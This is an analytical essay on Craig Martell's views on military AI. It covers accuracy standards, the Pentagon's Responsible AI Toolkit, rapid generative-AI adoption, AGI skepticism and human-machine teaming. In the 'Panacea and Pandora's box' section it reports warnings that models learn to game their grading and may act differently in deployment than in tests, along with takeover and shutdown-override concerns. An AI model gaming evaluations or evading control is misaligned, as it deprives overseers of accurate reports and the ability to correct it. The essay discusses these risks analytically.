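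The following month, one of the Global Information Dominance Experiments tested generative AI with logistics staff who had to recommend quickly how to move supplies. Some had a generative AI tool that showed its sources, and others worked without one. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the experiments, told the CSIS audience that such tools were proving valuable for searching open-source information and promising for first drafts. He did not give scores, but the two uses he named are close to those Martell had called low risk.

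The task force reported in December 2024, eight months after Martell left. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* describes widespread administrative and operational opportunities, but says that units were already struggling to expand their pilot projects. They lacked computing power and skilled people, and the department's purchasing rules suited hardware better than software. Hallucinations, security flaws, poor explainability and "limited test and evaluation techniques" all restricted where the department could use the technology. The task force wanted leaders to use it only in situations it was well suited to.

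The task force recommended more pilots, with testers embedded in them, and told the department to rely on commercial models unless these could not do a military task. It also recommended its own closure. The department's permanent offices took over the work, with the CDAO leading all eight remaining tasks. Hicks had always meant the group to be temporary, so its closure was not a rejection of Martell's caution. In sixteen months the task force had produced a good list of uses and problems, but not the published standard that Martell had asked for. Its summary has no maturity model and no accuracy threshold for any use.

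### The Responsible AI Toolkit

The Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, two years before Martell arrived, requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the reliability principle, each system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety and effectiveness within those uses. Acceptability conditions would have quantified that requirement.

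Martell's office turned the principles into a procedure, the Responsible AI Toolkit, which it announced on 14 November 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023). CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* sets out the toolkit's six steps, known by the acronym SHIELD. A project team sets the foundations, makes its requirements concrete, improves the design, evaluates the project's status, logs the work for others to trace, and monitors the system for problems. The team also writes "statements of concern", short factual descriptions of what could go wrong, and uses them to plan how to reduce each risk.

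The office drew mostly on existing material, including worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and an engineering standard for ethical design. It combined these into one process that a team can tailor to its project, and specified who should answer each question so that a programme manager does not have to know everything. It also wrote a guide to AI risks in defence and listed more than 70 tools, most of them open-source. In December 2024, under Plumb, the office released a version for generative AI with 33 more tools. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) mentions a guide that helps users decide whether they need generative AI, a question Martell often asked.

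The toolkit's main weakness is that nobody has to use it. The CDAO called the process voluntary when it launched the toolkit, so a team in a hurry can skip it. Teams that do use it evaluate themselves, though a thorough team can still learn a lot from it.

Monitoring was the last step and the one Martell regretted not getting further on. At the 2025 panel discussion, he said it matters in war because a system that has learned to tell roads from cattle paths may stop recognising a road after bombs have cratered it. A model that once met the five-nines standard can therefore fall below it without anyone changing the model.

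### Faster adoption since 2025

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offered its three million military and civilian staff a version of Google's Gemini. Hegseth told all of them to start using it immediately. "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day," he wrote in a message that Lopez quotes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

Hegseth went further in a memo of 9 January 2026, which the Department of War (2026) issued as its AI strategy. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding and created a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law. Vendors' newest models were to reach the troops within 30 days of public release. One of his seven leading projects was to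 develop AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which includes the kinetic uses for which Martell had ruled out language models.

Hegseth also redefined responsible AI in a speech reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He said it meant "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and lawfully, and that the days of "equitable AI" were gone. The CDAO has kept the toolkit but renamed it the AI Assurance Toolkit, and still describes it as a self-evaluation based on the department's ethical principles.

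The new strategy kept some of Martell's ideas. Hegseth ordered every part of the department to hand over a catalogue of its data, told programme managers to buy systems with open interfaces, and asked for measures of how AI affected missions. But he also made speed of deployment a measure of success, and the only quality he told the CDAO to set benchmarks for was "model objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning. A model could meet that standard and still make factual errors, such as inventing a part number.

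His 30-day deadline is very hard to combine with five nines. Each new model would need its own test, and for a single use, checking 300,000 answers at one a minute would take about 30 people working full time for the whole month. The department could do this for a few dangerous uses, but not for everything that three million people might ask.

*Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that by June 2026, 1.5 million people were using GenAI.mil and officials were boasting that it helped them generate reports to Congress. Martell would have allowed this if the writers edited the drafts and answered for them. ChatGPT and Grok joined the site on 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that months of security testing came first, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent,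 2026) adds that both are cleared to handle sensitive unclassified data. That clearance covers how safely a system stores and processes data, not how often its answers are right. Lopez wrote that users could now get "a first, second and third opinion", but three models can make the same mistake.

Anthropic's Claude was also due to join the site. According to Vincent, the company insisted on contract terms barring its models from lethal autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon demanded access for all "lawful purposes". The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department's actions were "illegal and baseless". The Pentagon's own AI chief had proposed a limit on weapons use in 2023.

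Outside the Pentagon, people still disagree about how strict the standard should be. New Lines Institute's *The Safety-Critical Standard* (2026) takes a position close to Martell's. It argues that complex machine-learning models come with no performance guarantees, so nobody should trust them unsupervised where a failure would cause harm. An article in War on the Rocks warns that if engineers alone define what is trustworthy, the military may spend heavily on systems it can never fully field. Both points are reasonable, and they conflict less if the standard is looser for uses where mistakes would hurt few people, such as filling out travel forms.

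### How close current models come

Models have improved greatly since 2023. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), four models each solved all 52 standard engineering problems. But a perfect score on 52 problems establishes, with 95% confidence, only that a model is right more than about 94% of the time. On a harder set of 25 problems, a score of 23 was compatible with a true accuracy from 75% to 98%. Tests of this size are useful for comparing strong models with weak ones, but they are far too small to verify five nines (99.999%).

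The results also don't show how often a model would solve the same problem again, because the researchers counted only its first scored reply to each one. That consistency matters in the field, where many soldiers may ask the same question.

At its error rate on the distance questions in *FlowBench*, GPT-6 Astra would give 14,400 wrong answers in 100,000, while Martell would allow one. Many questions about equipment don't require spatial judgement, but a soldier who photographs a half-connected radio and asks which cable goes where would be relying on the model's spatial judgement.

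## His doubts about AGI and AI hype

Martell's doubts about AI go beyond its error rates. He says that AI is only statistics and does not think, that it is not a single technology, and that it is neither a panacea nor a Pandora's box. He usually makes these claims together, but they rest on different arguments, and some have held up better than others.

### What he has said about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Two statements by Martell about AGI came out on 22 April 2025, and they express different views. "I'm not a fan of even the goal of AGI," he told Expert Insights. He said it would be great if somebody achieved it, but he would rather a company offered him ten things it did well than one model meant to do everything.

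The other statement was *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), an article for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. It called US leadership in AGI "vital" to the country's economy and security. The article is mostly about how to run a national AGI project if the government starts one, so it does not flatly contradict the interview, but it is much more favourable to AGI. Matt Chessen leads work on the geopolitics of AGI at the research organisation RAND, and joint articles involve compromise, so the interview is probably the better guide to Martell's own view.

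Martell did not mention human extinction in either place. The Washington Times wrote in March 2024 that he had warned against claims that AI could solve or cause "existential problems", but "existential" was the reporter's word. He told Congress that an adversary having AI "doesn't mean every fear that we have will come to pass".

### Statistics at scale

Martell told the Associated Press in autumn 2023 that all AI is "counting the past to predict the future". Aerospace America quoted him in January 2026 as saying, "There is no thinking, there is no cognition, there is no magic." In an interview on 25 March 2026, which Axios' *Future of Defense* (2026) announced that day, he said that AI would not lead to "cognitive machines".

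He gave his fullest argument at the September 2025 panel discussion that Schick published. He said that "Linear regression is AI" and described deep learning as a variant of logistic regression with "billions and billions of variables". Linear regression fits a line to past data. To predict a truck's fuel use, an analyst might multiply the distance by one number and the load by another, add the results, and choose the multipliers that best fit earlier trips. Logistic regression passes such a sum through a curve that turns it into a probability.

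The comparison is fair for a single unit of a neural network, but it leaves out what happens when engineers stack the units in layers. A single weighted sum cannot, for example, sound an alarm only when exactly one of two switches is on. Suppose one switch adds *a*, the other adds *b*, and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold *t*. The alarm must stay silent when both switches are off, so *t* is at least zero. Either switch alone must set it off, so *a* and *b* are both greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, so the alarm sounds when both switches are on.

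A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one switch is on, another detects that both are, and the alarm sounds when only the "at least one" unit is active. A statistician could get the same result by manually adding a variable for "both on". A deep network learns such variables from the data, so it differs from a regression in more than size.

Martell told Expert Insights that "neural net", "mixture of experts" and "reasoning model" are just names that sound good. He is right that the names prove nothing, though they don't count against the technology either. He also liked the feature that displays a model's "thinking" as it works, because a user can see early when it goes wrong. "I was going to say thinking, but I don't want to say that," he added.

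Martell relied on the philosopher John Searle's book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* for his doubts about conscious machines. He says that developers are building simulated brains, but that a conscious machine would probably need an artificial brain, designed with an understanding of how real brains produce consciousness. This may be right about consciousness, but it has little bearing on ability. A simulated calculation gives a real answer, so a machine with no inner life could still prove a theorem or plan an attack.

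Martell also conceded that "sentience might just be statistics", though he doubted it. If that is possible, he cannot show that a system doesn't think merely by pointing out that it is statistical.

Recent work in mathematics is good evidence that the way developers train a system does not by itself limit what it can do. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. The three wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson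 described the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and said that such use of AI had become standard. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, appeared the same month.

AI could not have copied these results from its training data, because nobody had found them before. Martell could reply that mathematics is pattern recognition too. He told Expert Insights that humans are "not as special as we think we are", and that he found it amazing how much pattern recognition seems like intelligence. That reply would fit his description of AI as statistics at scale, but if statistics at scale can produce new mathematics, the description does not work as a warning to expect less of AI.

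At the March 2024 House Armed Services Committee hearing, Martell called the pitch that AI would "reason for us" overhyped. His criticism was defensible for the models then on sale, but it no longer fits what the best models do in mathematics. Mathematics is a favourable case because experts can check a proof, and a model that succeeds there may still write a bad intelligence summary.

### One technology or many

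Martell's second claim is that military competition in AI is not a race for a single technology. When the Associated Press asked in 2023 whether China was winning the AI arms race, he called the metaphor "somewhat flawed", because the nuclear arms race was about one technology and AI is a set of them. In March 2024 he told Congress that vendors sold AI on the idea that "if we have it, we win, and if they have it, we lose". In September 2025 he again said that there is no single "it" to have, because different problems need different data and different models.

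Martell even wanted to get rid of the term "artificial intelligence", which he said John McCarthy had coined in the 1950s as a buzzword for raising funds. In November 2026 the federal government replaced it with "super intelligence", which some experts consider "more aspirational than accurate" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). Martell's old office became the Super Intelligence Office. The Pentagon said its mission had not changed (Military AI, 2026, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*).

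In 2023 Martell's claim described military AI fairly well. A program that predicted engine failures had little in common with a drone's vision system or a chatbot. General-purpose models have since weakened the claim. GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm, and it also did best when Artificial Analysis gave language models ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Such models also write software. Improving one of them may improve many uses, so a country with the best model could gain an advantage in many fields at once.

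In April 2025, Martell asked, "Why do we care that it can do everything all at once?" He wanted many small models, each aimed at a particular use, because only a few rich companies could afford to build large ones. Universities and people in garages could compete if the models were smaller. This is a reasonable argument about market power, but it doesn't show that small models work better.

However, Astra succeeded in only 61 of 100 robot test episodes. The same model can be excellent at one job and mediocre at another, so a buyer still has to test it on each job.

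Chessen and Martell gave a better argument for Martell's conclusion about winning than the claim that AI is many technologies. They wrote that AGI would be a general-purpose technology, useful in countless fields, and that the country that applied it best would gain the most. Electricity is a single technology, but having it first did not decide any war. Chessen and Martell called the belief in a "wonder weapon" "dangerous and misguided", and pointed out that knowledge of the current methods had spread around the world since 2017.

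Unlike electricity, AI already helps to develop better AI, which weakens the comparison. If that process became fast enough, a small lead could grow before rivals caught up. Chessen and Martell did not address this possibility, which is the main reason some people expect the first country with AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

At the 2024 hearing, Representative Rich McCormick raised a more immediate problem. China talks about taking Taiwan, which he said makes practically all of America's AI chips, so one side could deny the technology to the other. Martell agreed that chips were a matter of national security and said he had meant only the models. By January 2026 he was arguing that the competition might be about using AI well in the cases that matter most, rather than about models, algorithms or even chips. McCormick's point still applies, because a country can't run its models without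 chips.

### Apollo or Manhattan

In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Chessen and Martell preferred the Apollo programme as a model. By their figures, the two programmes each cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. But the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses.

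They argued that secrecy would make the public lose trust in AI. Nuclear power had caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, they wrote, yet people associated it with the bomb and its growth slowed. A Manhattan Project could also provoke a race that America might lose, because AI needs huge amounts of electricity and China was expanding its power generation five times as fast as America was. Their Apollo-style programme would teach people to use AI, pay for research into approaches that companies neglect, and collect data on how experts solve real problems. It would also fund safety research and new power plants, and include talks with China to avoid escalation.

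Most of these proposals make sense without the Apollo analogy. Apollo is a strange model for Martell to choose, because he objects to treating AI as a race for a single prize, and Apollo was a race against the Soviet Union with one target and a deadline.

Chessen and Martell also wanted the programme to be open, but with protection against theft for models that might cost $100 billion to train by 2027. The need for that protection is the best argument for the other side. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* says that scientists provided the breakthroughs in the 1940s, but the Army built the secret cities and secured the facilities. A government could publish research and teach the public while keeping the most capable models under guard, but that would combine parts of both programmes.

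### Panacea and Pandora's box

Martell told the Associated Press in 2023 that AI was not a Pandora's box. At the hearing on 22 March 2024 he said it was not a panacea either, and he used both words again in September 2025. He argued that having AI would not solve every problem and that an enemy having it would not make every fear come true, so people should judge each use separately.

This is true, but AI could still cause a catastrophe if just one of the serious fears came true. Martell said at the same hearing that the country did have to worry about particular uses of AI, but the worry about losing control of AI is not about any particular use.

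Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in November 2026. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

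These are forecasts, and Christiano's three years may turn out to be far too short. But his argument requires only that training reward the wrong thing, which a statistician should find easy to believe. The machine need not be conscious, or think in any sense that Martell denies. The argument also casts doubt on Martell's favourite remedy, testing each use, because a model that has learned to game its grading may not behave in the field as it did in the test.

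Some people in defence want to prepare for AGI now. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall described two races, one with China for economic and military power and the other to keep control of AI. He warned that winning the first in the wrong way could mean losing control of AI. He wanted tighter export controls, research into shutdown mechanisms that a superhuman system could not override, early warning of foreign AGI programmes and a treaty with Beijing. He said that the AGI race with China could only be "survived" and, like Martell, rejected the idea that having AGI first would make a country safe.

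Beall relied heavily on warnings from people who run AI companies, and even on reports that they were buying bunkers, which is poor evidence. Some defence writing is even more speculative. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, includes a scenario in which American and Chinese AGI systems destroy each other in 2030 and return humanity to the seventeenth century.

People can prepare for AGI without believing such a story. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, which must report by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Its senior officials are to write policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, including AGI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold note that the same defence act requires a standard way to assess the models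 the Pentagon already uses, something like what Martell had long wanted. Congress evidently saw no conflict between assessing current models and preparing for AGI.

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war at Georgia Tech, goes further than Martell. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". He argued that AI companies and defence contractors profit from both hopes and fears about AGI. He also argued that machines can observe, predict and act, but war depends on judgement about goals and values, which remains human because computers "don't give a damn".

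The point about incentives is a good reason to distrust sales pitches, but it cannot show that a forecast is false, and Christiano's warning is not a sales pitch. Lindsay is right that people choose what a war is for, but a system without values of its own can still do harm by pursuing a badly chosen score. Lindsay also defines AGI as a single system that exceeds people in all areas, but a system could fall well short of that and still change the balance of power. His more ordinary worries are stronger, especially that leaders will start wars because they expect too much of AI. Martell's attack on "magical pixie dust" is useful against that mistake.

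### When the world changes

Martell told the September 2025 panel that a model can fail because its builders gathered the wrong data, or because the world changed after they gathered the right data. This is his most durable argument, and his example of the bombed road illustrates it.

Suppose a road detector finds 95% of intact roads but only 40% of cratered ones. If bombing craters half the roads, the detector will find about 68% of them overall. The 95% was measured correctly, but under the conditions before the bombing. An enemy who knows about this weakness can also choose changes that lower the detection rate further.

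A general-purpose model might recognise the cratered road, because its training data probably included pictures of similar roads. That makes Martell's example a little dated, but small changes still cause the best models to make mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) that the top five models scored at least 96% on easy questions when tested once, but averaged 86% when they had to answer consistently correctly across repeats and close variants.

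This argument needs no theory about whether machines think. Generals who prepare for the last war make the same mistake, and they certainly think.

### Human-machine teaming

Martell concludes that people should correct statistical systems while using them, through human-machine teaming, because such systems are "guaranteed to be sometimes wrong". His example is adaptive cruise control, where the driver brakes if the car gets too close to the one ahead.

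He told Expert Insights that this works because the driver sees the error at once, knows how to drive, and can correct it with the brake or steering wheel. A bad shirt recommendation from an online shop is even easier to deal with, because the customer just doesn't buy the shirt. A generated paragraph is much harder to check. Martell told Congress that AI was useful for helping experts do their jobs better, and dangerous when people wanted to use it to replace experts with novices.

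His military example was Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that he had watched in use. The system might be right 60% of the time, he said, but it produced an answer far faster than a person could. An expert corrected the other 40%, the result went into another system, and a second expert corrected that system's output. The accuracy of the final result depends heavily on how well the experts check. If each expert catches nine errors in ten, each stage is right 96% of the time, and both stages are right about 92% of the time. If each catches only half, the figure for both stages falls to 64%.

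When a system is very accurate, a person working with it can make the results worse. Suppose the system is right 99% of the time, and the person catches half of its errors but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers. Together they will be right only about 97.5% of the time. Martell told the January 2026 conference that AI would make people better at their jobs and that fears of losing them were misplaced. That holds as long as the person improves the results, which he assumed but did not show.

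He also insisted at that conference that "the onus of the output is still our responsibility", meaning that whoever uses a system answers for its errors. He held suppliers responsible too. According to Censer, he complained that industry had "punted the evaluation" of AI to its customers, and said that nobody would deliver an F-35 and leave the buyer to find out whether it worked.

This rule is harder to follow at high speed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. If each target took half an hour to check, the work would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. Colonel Arnel David, who led NATO's adoption of the same system, told the September 2025 panel that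 his commander wanted to handle 1,000 targets in an hour. At half an hour per target, that would take 500 people working at once. David said that a human was always in the loop, but one person approving 1,000 targets in an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each.

Martell had already told The Washington Times that it was no longer always possible to keep a human in the loop. An officer who can't check each target can still be held responsible for switching the system on, but that doesn't prevent a strike on the wrong target. Preventing one then depends on "justified confidence", the knowledge of a system's limits that people gain by training with it. Drivers can build that confidence over months and still brake if it turns out to be misplaced. A commander using a very fast system needs that knowledge before the fight, and needs someone to notice when the fight has made it out of date.

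The office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).
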